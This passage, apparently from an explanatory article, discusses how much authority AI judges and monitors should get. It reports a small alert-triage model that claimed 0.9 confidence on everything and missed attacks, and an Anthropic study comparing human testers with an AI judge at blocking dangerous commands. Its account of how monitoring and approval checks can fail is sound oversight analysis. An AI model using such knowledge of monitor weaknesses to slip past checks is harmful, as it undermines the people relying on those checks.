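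A limit based on the model's own confidence is less reliable. Canale tried replacing Gemini 4 with a small model trained on labelled alerts. The small model gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, so it always met the pipeline's confidence requirement, and one version missed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict. The rule that sent high-risk alerts to analysts still worked because it didn't depend on the model's stated confidence.

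How much authority a judge should have also depends on who would otherwise make the decision. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the product. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
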